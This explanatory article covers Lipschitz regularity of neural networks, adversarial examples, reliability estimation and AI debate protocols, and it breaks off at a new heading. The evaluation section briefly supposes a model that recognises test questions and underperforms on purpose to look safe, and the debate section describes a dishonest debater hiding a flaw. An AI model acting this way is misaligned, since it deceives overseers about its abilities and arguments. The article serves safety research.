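# Regularity of learned functions: predicting a model's response from its responses to nearby inputs

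## What does it mean for a learned function to be regular?

A function is regular to the extent that its value at one input can be predicted from its values at nearby inputs. Mathematicians have long studied this property under names such as continuity and Lipschitz continuity. It matters in machine learning because nobody can check how a trained model behaves on every input.

A neural network is a function of this kind. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies the list by tables of stored numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear rule, and repeats this over several layers. The output is another list of numbers, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a collection of examples are mostly right. The function, f, is then fixed. Running f on one input takes little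 computation, but nobody can run it on every input, because even a small grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible versions. All anyone knows of f is therefore its outputs on the inputs that have been tried.

The table of known values of f doesn't determine its value at the next input, because infinitely many functions match the table and differ everywhere else. To predict f at an untried input, we need a limit on how quickly f changes. Regularity provides that limit, so we can use a known value to estimate f at nearby inputs and bound the error.

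Learning methods make a similar assumption. Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, argues that they presuppose, usually without stating it, that outcomes do not differ abruptly between close cases. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) calls this principle local generalization, and warns that methods relying on it alone need examples covering every rise and fall of the function they are to learn. Both works concern the relation in the world that a model should capture. Whether the trained model is itself regular is a separate question, which anyone who can run the model can investigate.

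### Choosing the distances

Whether two inputs are close depends on how we measure the distance between them. A distance d(x, y) is zero when x and y are identical, has the same value in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance from x to y through a third input. The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a stated distance of it.

There are several common ways to measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and they can give different results. Suppose we brighten every pixel of a 784-pixel picture by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel, is 0.01. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 0.28. If we instead brighten only one pixel of the original, by 0.28, the Euclidean distance is still 0.28, but the maximum distance is also 0.28, 28 times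 as large as before. A neighbourhood of radius 0.05 under the maximum distance therefore includes the evenly brightened picture but not the one with a single brightened pixel. Units also matter, since storing brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 makes every distance 255 times as large.

Outputs need a distance too. A classifier's final answer is a label, and if the classifier uses more than one label, its answer must change abruptly somewhere, so researchers usually measure the scores that determine the label. None of these distances captures similarity in meaning. Photographs of one object from two viewpoints can be far apart in pixel values, and choosing a distance for sentences is itself a research problem.

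### The Lipschitz constant and what it predicts

With d as the distance on inputs and D as the distance on outputs, a function is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. If the input moves by some distance, the output moves by at most L times that distance. The definition doesn't require the function to have a derivative. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives a version that uses different distances for inputs and outputs, which is unusual in mathematics but useful for proving guarantees about networks. The constant depends on the distances used, so they need to be stated with it.

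A bound on a function's Lipschitz constant lets us use its outputs at known inputs to limit what it can return at a nearby input. Suppose f takes one number and returns one number, its Lipschitz constant is at most 2, and two runs gave f(0) = 0.2 and f(0.4) = 0.8. The input 0.1 is 0.1 away from 0, so f(0.1) is within 0.2 of f(0), between 0 and 0.4. It is also 0.3 away from 0.4, so f(0.1) is within 0.6 of f(0.4), between 0.2 and 1.4. Together, these limits put f(0.1) between 0.2 and 0.4.

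The same reasoning works for any number of runs, in any number of dimensions. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the tested inputs and y₁, y₂ and so on for their outputs. Then

upper limit at x = the smallest of all the values yₖ + L · d(x, xₖ)

lower limit at x = the largest of all the values yₖ − L · d(x, xₖ)

*Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (Beliakov, 2026) builds a prediction method on these formulas. The best guess is the midpoint between the limits, which has the smallest possible worst-case error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the same formula. The midpoint is never wrong by more than L times the distance to the nearest tested input. In the example, that bound is 0.2, but the true worst-case error is 0.1 because the run at 0.4 narrows the limits.

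The table keeps the two runs and varies L and the place of the prediction.

| L | Possible values of f(0.1) | Possible values of f(0.6) | Possible values of f(1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35 exactly | 0.5 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −1.2 to 2.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 1.6 | −3.2 to 4.8 |
| 10 | −0.8 to 1.2 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −9.2 to 10.8 |

If the output is a probability, the row for L = 10 is useless, since every interval in it covers everything from 0 to 1. Distance from the tested inputs widens the interval mostly outside the tested range. With L = 2, the interval is 0.2 wide at every input from 0.05 to 0.35, because moving away from the run at 0 loosens it as fast as moving toward the run at 0.4 tightens it. Past 0.4 there is no run on the far side to tighten it, so each further step of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the width.

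All of this depends on the value of L, which the two runs cannot determine. The slope between the two points is 1.5, so L must be at least 1.5, but the runs give no upper bound. An upper bound has to come from elsewhere, and a useful one is hard to find for a large network.

### Local constants and the Jacobian norm

One constant for all inputs is often too blunt. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because it gets steeper without end. Between −1 and 1 its constant is 2, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it is 1.2. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the local Lipschitz constant over a region X as

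L(f, X) is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of D(f(x), f(y)) / d(x, y) over all pairs of different inputs x and y in X.

The local Lipschitz constant is defined like the global one, but with both inputs confined to a region. To predict a response near a tested input, the constant for a region around that input is enough, and it is often far smaller than the global constant.

Derivatives give another way to find the local Lipschitz constant. The Jacobian of f at x is the table of its partial derivatives at x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The Jacobian norm is the largest rate, over all directions, at which the output changes as the input moves away from x. Over a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the largest Jacobian norm equals the local Lipschitz constant. Along the straight line from x to y, the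 output changes at a rate no greater than the largest Jacobian norm, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance between x and y. This argument fails on a horseshoe-shaped region, where a function can change slowly all the way round the bend and still have very different values at the two tips, even though the tips are close together.

Many networks use the ReLU rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis extended the link to such networks by using the derivatives from the points around each kink, and mixtures of those derivatives. Software can return a wrong slope where a ReLU has a kink. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library returns 2 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that such errors can arise only in a set of ReLU networks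 that has measure zero among all possible weights.

The Jacobian norm at a single input does not determine the largest norm over a region. For example, x² has slope 0 at zero and a nonzero slope everywhere else. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small network to sort points in a square into three classes and mapped its Jacobian norm over the square. The norm was highest near the boundaries between classes, where a small change in input is most likely to change the predicted class.

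### When one number is not enough

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant although they never jump. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is the standard case. Its average slope between 0 and a small number h is 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The Hölder condition covers such functions by allowing a power of the distance:

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ C · d(x, y)^α, with α greater than 0 and at most 1.

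With α = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition. With α = 1/2, which suits the square root, halving the output error requires an input four times as close. A smaller α also requires more data. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, showed that the best achievable squared error at a point, when learning from n noisy samples, shrinks as n to the power −2α/(2α + d*), up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the number of dimensions along which the inputs actually vary. At that rate, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many samples when α = 1 and d* = 1. When d* = 10, it takes 64 times as many if α = 1 and 2,048 times as many if α = 1/2.

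The modulus of continuity drops the fixed formula altogether and records the worst change at each scale:

ω(t) = the largest value of D(f(x), f(y)) over all pairs of inputs with d(x, y) ≤ t.

The modulus of continuity is a curve rather than a single number like the Lipschitz constant. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, argue that this makes it a better description of a network. One of their examples is tanh, an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to 1, on the interval from −100 to 100. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which is its slope at zero. Its modulus of continuity is 2 · tanh(t/2), where t is the distance between two inputs, because the output changes most when the inputs are equally far from zero on opposite sides.

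| Distance t between inputs | Largest change allowed by L = 1 | Largest actual change ω(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.9998 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.0000 |

The Lipschitz constant gives an almost exact bound for small steps, but its bound for the longest step is a hundred times too large, because no two outputs can differ by more than 2. The constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t over all t, so it describes the scale at which the function is steepest and describes other scales poorly. The curve ω(t) also covers functions that satisfy no Hölder condition. Dölz and colleagues give the example 1/|log x − 2|, set to 0 at x = 0. Reducing x from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only about halves the difference between the function's output and its value at zero.

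A modulus of continuity still takes the worst case over all inputs, although a function can vary much faster in some regions than in others. Banerjee and Sarkar drew 1,000 noisy samples from the Doppler function, a standard test curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and more slowly further along, and fitted a small network to all of them at once. The network followed the slower part well but smoothed away the oscillations, mostly below x = 0.2. They then fitted a separate network for each prediction, using only the nearest samples. With five neighbours, this method tracked the rapid oscillations but was noisy where the curve varied slowly. With twenty, it was smoother there but missed the rapid oscillations. The best local version reduced the median squared error from 0.023 to 0.003. How far a known output can be used to predict nearby ones therefore depends on the input, and ordinary training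 can produce a function much more regular than the true one.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers began studying neighbourhoods because of the opposite failure, in which a tiny change to an input changes the network's answer. People arguing for deep networks had assumed that a network gives the right answer very close to its training examples, since a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that made the network give a wrong label of their choosing. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, with changes that people can hardly see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image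 classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model's answer changes although the right answer does not.

Changes chosen to cause errors can do so at sizes where random changes cause few or no errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel were enough to make a network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, the digits were barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The chosen changes also worked on a network they were not made for. When enlarged to size 0.1, changes made for a network trained on half of the data caused a network trained on the other half to misclassify 43%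 of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes networks' vulnerability mainly to their linearity, whereas earlier explanations involved non-linearity and overfitting. A simple linear score shows how this could happen. If the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixel values, with each weight either 0.1 or -0.1, then shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 0.784, because all the small changes add up. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.028. This function is about as well-behaved as a function can be, since its slope is the same everywhere, yet its Lipschitz constant is 2.8 under the Euclidean distance and 78.4 under the maximum distance.

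The discovery started a large literature. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list of adversarial example papers that the researcher Nicholas Carlini kept until September 2025 had 13,697 entries. Theoretical work continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Regular, accurate, general, smooth

A regular function is not necessarily accurate. Khromov and Singh, and also Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, point out that a function that returns the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless. A correct function may even have to be steep. If two inputs lie 0.1 apart and their correct outputs are 0 and 1, every function that gets both right has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10.

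The 2013 MNIST experiments show that a model's accuracy and its resistance to input changes are only loosely related, with no fixed trade-off between them. A linear classifier trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights failed on every training image only after an average change of 0.14 per pixel, and it misclassified 20% of the test digits. With a light penalty, a change of 0.062 was enough, and the test error was 7.4%. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the figures were 0.065 and 1.54%, so it was more accurate than the lightly penalised classifier and slightly more resistant.

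Generalisation means average performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. That average can be excellent even if the function behaves erratically on inputs that the source rarely produces, so a network with 1.54% test error can have an adversarial example close to every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such examples are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Their results fit the looser claim that there is nearly always one within a short distance. Strict density is impossible for a network with continuous scores, because wherever one score is highest, it stays highest throughout some small neighbourhood. Banerjee and Sarkar make a related criticism of statistical theory, in which a method can be optimal on average but badly wrong in a small region.

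"Smooth" is the most confusing term. Rosca and colleagues call it "a broad, vague, catch all term" in work on neural networks, where it often means what regularity means here. In mathematics, a smooth function has many derivatives, but it can still be hard to predict from nearby values. For example, sin(1000x) has infinitely many derivatives but swings from −1 to 1 within a distance of about 0.003. The function |x| is much easier to predict because its Lipschitz constant is 1, even though it has a kink at zero and so no derivative there.

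Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem about training. They start with any infinitely differentiable network and add an infinitely differentiable bump that is zero at every training example but not at a chosen held-out input, with a height that depends on the weights. The original and altered networks have identical outputs, losses and weight updates on the training data throughout training, but training changes their outputs at the held-out input by different amounts. Prediction is possible only with a bound on the size of the derivatives. Litman and Guo showed that, under such a bound on m derivatives, whatever the training data leave undetermined shrinks as the gaps between training examples close. The result is useful in practice only when m is much larger than the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

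## Why do safety arguments depend on what happens near tested inputs?

A safety argument has to cover inputs that nobody has tested. Regularity is one way to draw conclusions about them from the tested inputs. Random sampling is another, and it doesn't require regularity.

### What random tests establish on their own

Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs at random from those the model will receive in use, and the model responds correctly to all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This bound holds no matter how much the model's responses to nearby inputs differ.

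Stronger claims need proportionally more tests. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that ordinary accuracy testing of a classifier also needs a large sample to show that errors are rare. Such testing works only if the test set represents the inputs in use.

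The bound applies only to the average failure rate over the test distribution. Suppose a model fails on every input of one kind, which makes up 0.05% of that distribution. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 random tests include none of these inputs, and the overall failure rate of 0.05% is well within the bound. But a user who sends only that kind of input gets a failure every time. If a change of market raises the share of these inputs to 20%, the overall failure rate rises to at least 20%.

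Safety arguments often have to cover a particular untested input, the worst input an attacker could find, or the inputs of a new group of users. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L helps in all three cases. If the output at a tested input is acceptable by some margin, the bound implies that outputs stay acceptable throughout a neighbourhood of that input, including at inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

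Evaluations of language models for dangerous abilities have the same gap between what is tested and what is claimed. Most are black-box evaluations, in which testers look only at the model's inputs and outputs. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. It will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. Any claim about real tasks depends on the assumption that the test questions represent them well, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify such assumptions.

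In an extreme case, a program could store a capable model's answers to the evaluation questions and return nothing for any other question. It would get exactly the same score as the model, so the score alone doesn't show how a system responds to other questions. A model might also recognise the test questions and deliberately do badly on them to look safe, then behave differently elsewhere.

For this reason Barnett and Thiergart treat evaluations as lower bounds on ability. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the testers asked in the wrong way. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs called buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. The improvement shows that the original tests were far from covering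 the inputs that mattered. It isn't evidence that the model was irregular, because the new set-up changed its inputs a great deal.

### Covering every input

If L is known, a finite number of tests can in principle establish safety at every input. Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube. The output is a danger score that must not exceed 0.5. Testers find a score of at most 0.4 at every input they try, and they have a proof that L is at most 10 under the maximum distance. Any input within 0.01 of a tested one then has a score of at most 0.4 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.5. If every point of the cube lies within 0.01 of a tested input, the score is acceptable everywhere.

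The neighbourhood of radius 0.01 around a tested input is a small cube with sides of 0.02. Fifty of these fit along each side of the unit cube, so covering the unit cube takes 50^d tests. Fewer tests can't cover it, because each small cube fills only 1/50^d of the volume. For other values of L and the same tolerance, the number of tests is (5L)^d, with 5L rounded up to a whole number.

| L | Tests in 1 dimension | Tests in 2 dimensions | Tests in 10 dimensions | Tests in 784 dimensions |
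|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | about 10⁷ | about 10^548 |
| 10 | 50 | 2,500 | about 10^17 | about 10^1332 |
| 100 | 500 | 250,000 | about 10^27 | about 10^2116 |

At a million tests per second, the ten-dimensional case with L = 10 would take about 3,100 years. With L = 1, it would take ten seconds, so a more regular function is much easier to check. But lowering L doesn't make the method practical for pictures with 784 pixels. With L = 0.2, a single test at the centre of the cube is enough, but such a function hardly varies, and with L = 0.4 the method needs 2^784 tests.

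A partial cover is still useful when the distribution shifts. Suppose 90% of the inputs from a new group of users lie within 0.01 of tested inputs that scored at most 0.4. Then at most 10% of the new inputs can have an unacceptable score, even if the old users almost never sent similar inputs. Applying the same reasoning to a single input gives a certified radius, a distance within which the model's answer provably stays the same.

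Realistic inputs may also occupy only a small part of the cube. Most combinations of 784 pixel values look like static, and photographs of one object might vary in only three ways, such as the object's horizontal position, its size and the brightness of the light. If three numbers between 0 and 1 determine each picture, testers can cover the possible values of those numbers instead of the pixels. The relevant Lipschitz constant is then the one for the whole function from the three numbers to the score, which is at most L times the constant of the step that turns the numbers into a picture. If this product is 10, 125,000 tests are enough. But the guarantee covers only pictures that the three numbers can produce, so it doesn't cover a picture altered by a scratch on the lens or by an attacker who changes single pixels.

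Some AI developers have relied on a similar argument about successive models. Barnett and Thiergart describe safety policies under which a developer evaluates a model, assumes that somewhat larger models are also safe, and evaluates again before training goes beyond that range. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly included such a safety buffer. This is a one-dimensional cover of training scales instead of inputs. It works if weaker warning signs appear well before a dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that they do. The gap might be shorter than the interval between evaluations, or the warning signs and the ability might appear together. Developers have no equivalent of a known L, so they cannot calculate how far apart evaluations can safely be.

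### Estimating reliability from small cells

A full cover is not achievable for most classifiers, but estimating the failure rate doesn't require one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for estimating the probability that a classifier gets the next input in use wrong. It combines errors near known inputs with the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet. Zhao and colleagues had published a shorter version earlier.

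The method starts by dividing the input space into cells small enough for each to have a single right answer. This relies on r-separation, which means that inputs with different right answers are always at least 2r apart. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues observed r-separation in several image collections, with r three to seven times the radius researchers usually use when they test small changes to images. R-separation is a form of regularity in the right answers, so the trained network may still give several different answers within one cell. The method measures how often it does.

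Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004. No cell contained points with different labels, although points collected later with different labels might lie closer together.

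Each cell then gets a weight, the probability that an input in use falls inside it. Dong and colleagues estimate the density of inputs by placing a smooth bump on every collected data point and adding the bumps together, so the density is high where data are common. A cell's estimated weight is the density at its centre times its volume.

The next quantity is the error share, the fraction of a cell on which the network's answer is wrong. The method runs the network on random points from the cell and compares its answers with the correct one. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is the correct answer. If their labels disagree, the method sets the error share to 1 to be cautious. Most cells contain no data, and in those the method treats the network's most common answer as correct. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets an error share of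 zero.

Finally, the method adds up the cells. With w for a weight and e for an error share,

failure probability = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

The example below uses three invented cells. The last column is for the same network in a place where the difficult inputs in cell C are more common.

| Cell | Error share | Weight in use | Contribution | Contribution with weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
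| A | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0600 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0132 | 0.0634 |

Cell C receives 5% of the inputs but accounts for three quarters of the failures. When the operational profile changes, the failure probability rises from 1.3% to 6.3%. The testers can calculate this without running the network again, provided that inputs are still spread in the same way within each cell. If the error shares come from 1,000 random points per cell and the weights are exact, a normal approximation gives the 1.3% estimate an upper limit of about 1.6%, with 97.5% confidence.

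In the two-class example, Dong and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.49%. This weighted figure is higher than the plain average over cells, 0.30%, because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also common. However, the network was wrong on 1.80% of ordinary test points. If those points follow the operational profile, their error rate estimates the same probability and should be close to 0.49%. The voting rule for empty cells may explain some of the difference. The stated upper limit, 0.4899%, also looks too low. It fits the published formula only if the number listed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

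Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training on images with adversarial training, which replaces the images with adversarial examples made from them. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Images and training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
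| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. The ordinary network classified most photographs correctly but misclassified much of the space around them. Which network is better in practice depends on how real inputs are distributed within a cell. The method treats every point in a cell as equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to the picture. If cameras don't produce such noise, the test error may be the better measure.

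The MNIST estimates may also be low because they give common kinds of image too much weight. An image space has too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues sampled cells around images in the collection and weighted each by its estimated density. But if the collection already follows the operational profile, as they assume, common kinds of image are already common in the sample. Weighting by density then counts their frequency twice, which would lower the estimates because these images are probably the easy ones.

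The method was meant for robots, and Dong and colleagues tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage. To estimate the density, they used a second network to compress each picture from 196,608 numbers to eight. Adversarial training improved the vehicle's estimated reliability. On a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, it reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.99 to 0.80, and the estimates suggested that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall. They checked the method most directly on a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The tool has only 11 inputs, and the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples.

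Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, as in the covering argument. They also acknowledge that image data are too sparse to give an accurate operational profile, and that nobody knows the right answer in most empty cells. They admit that their voting rule is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it does worse than guessing. They treat the errors in all the weights and error shares as independent, which they say is hard to justify. Even so, they doubted that any other method achieved the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

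A failure probability for a classifier is only one part of an assurance case, the structured argument that a whole system is safe enough. Dong and colleagues traced how a wrong label could lead the underwater vehicle too close to equipment. Engineers could use the resulting diagram of failures to work back from a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle to the reliability that the classifier needs. Dong and colleagues suggested human divers' performance as the standard for the vehicle, but they had too little data on divers to set a figure. They also reported that existing safety standards did not fit systems with learned components and that revisions were still under way.

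### Regular arguments in AI debate

Work on AI debate also assumes regularity, but of a different function. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too long or difficult for people to check. Two systems argue about an answer before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the judge can settle a dispute about one step without following the whole argument.

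*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models such an argument as a procedure with T steps, some of which depend on human judgement. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. In one step, raters judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. They may disagree, so the step has a probability of getting the answer "yes". If one debater claims this probability is 3/4 and the other objects, raters examine that study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

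Small errors in such probabilities can add up. Suppose that a conclusion requires 1,000 judgements all to come out "yes". If each is certain, so is the conclusion. If each has a probability of 0.999 instead, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.37. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be K-Lipschitz. For any two sets of judgement probabilities,

change in the probability of the conclusion < K · (largest change in the probability of any one judgement)

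This is the Lipschitz condition again, with the judgement probabilities as the input and distance measured as the largest difference in any one judgement. In the example, K must be at least 632, because a change of 0.001 in each judgement changes the conclusion by 0.632. A procedure that picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and adopts its answer would need a K of only about 1. The condition concerns how the conclusion depends on the judgements and doesn't require the debaters' neural networks to be regular. A regular network can still produce an argument whose conclusion changes greatly when one judgement changes slightly.

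A debate with a smaller K needs fewer human judgements. An error of about 1/K in one judgement may be enough to change the conclusion, and detecting an error of that size takes about K² samples, so the number of human judgements grows as K², regardless of how many steps the argument has. This saves work when K is much smaller than the square root of T, so for an argument of a million steps K must be well below 1,000. The constants in the published protocol are so large that even K = 1 would take about 20 million judgements to settle a dispute, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but does not yet make that number practical.

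The 2023 protocol also requires a debater to write out the full argument. Earlier versions of debate avoided this by repeatedly splitting a claim into subclaims and choosing one to split next, but a dishonest debater could exploit the splitting. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that a factor exists, but neither can find the range that contains it, so the honest debater cannot point to the false subclaim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

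*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between a prover, which splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator, which assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim, and a human judges the last round. Before the first round, the prover receives a small reward that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's probability for the main claim. During the rounds, it is rewarded only for correctly predicting the direction of an error, so it gains little by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

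This protocol needs a condition called ρ-stability, whose definition Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a 2026 revision. A step is now ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimator's probability for each subclaim change the main claim's probability by at most ρε, even when the errors are linked. The original definition excluded strongly linked errors because it limited the error in each answer after every possible sequence of earlier answers. It also took ρ to be less than 1.

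An estimate for a main claim can be much less accurate when the errors in its subclaims are linked. Suppose a main claim holds if most of its twelve subclaims are true, and all twelve are true. An estimator might give a 95% chance that all the answers are "true" and a 5% chance that all are "false". Its probability for each subclaim is then off by only 0.05, and its probability for the main claim is off by the same amount. If the errors were independent, the main claim's probability would be off by only about 1 in 90,000, because at least half of the answers would have to be wrong for the main claim to fail.

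The value of ρ depends on how the subclaims support the main claim. For a majority vote among twelve subclaims, with a tie counting as failure, ρ is 2 if all the subclaims are true. It is 4 if only eight are true, because two errors among those eight are enough for a tie. If the main claim needs all twelve, a single error makes it fail and ρ is 12. The estimator can then assign probability 1 to exactly one subclaim being false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each individual estimate is off by only 1/12, but together the estimates imply that the main claim is certainly false.

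An honest prover with such a delicate argument can point only to small errors, so it may receive too little reward to be worth training on. Stability prevents this, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues need it to show that the protocol is useful, meaning that an honest prover with a good argument can win. A smaller ρ also reduces the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal, which is roughly ρ^d for d rounds, compared with q^d if the opponent picks at random among q subclaims. For three rounds with twelve subclaims each, ρ = 4 reduces the number from 1,728 to about 64.

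Safety, meaning that a prover cannot gain by being dishonest, doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can produce probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden flaw, and a low probability for an unstable but correct argument only means that a good answer goes unrewarded. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so individual verdicts can be wrong.

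Stability may be hard to achieve in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote, as in the majority example. Voting works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, which the protocol doesn't check, so if debaters use it, safety also depends on that independence. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit for this approach, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose having debaters supply proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain observations.

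## How can a network's Lipschitz constant be bounded from its weights?

A safety argument based on regularity needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Test runs can't provide one, but anyone who has the weights can try to prove a bound by calculation, because the weights determine the whole function.

Any upper bound on L also limits how far the output can move, but a looser bound requires more tests. The covering argument needs about (5L)^d tests in d dimensions, so a bound ten times too large multiplies the number of tests by ten in one dimension and by ten billion in ten dimensions. Distances below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

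### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. In any region of inputs where no unit switches, the network is linear, so the whole network's Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the on/off patterns that some input produces. A network with n units has up to 2^n such patterns.

For one hidden layer the problem has a simple form. Suppose

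f(x) = ReLU(v₁ · x) + ReLU(v₂ · x) + … + ReLU(vₙ · x)

where each vₖ is the list of weights of one unit. The gradient of f at x is the sum of the vₖ whose units are on. If none of the vₖ is a combination of the others, every on/off pattern occurs somewhere. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector that adding up some of the vₖ can produce. With 50 units there are about 10^15 selections to compare. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used networks of this kind to prove that computing the constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so none exists unless P = NP.

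Approximating the constant is also hard, at least under the maximum distance and one other common distance. Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain factor of the true value, and that this factor grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Their proof relies on the difficulty of approximating the largest set of unconnected points in a graph. They made a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is enough to make that graph problem hard.

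Both theorems are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that do well on ordinary networks or that compute only an upper bound.

### The product bound

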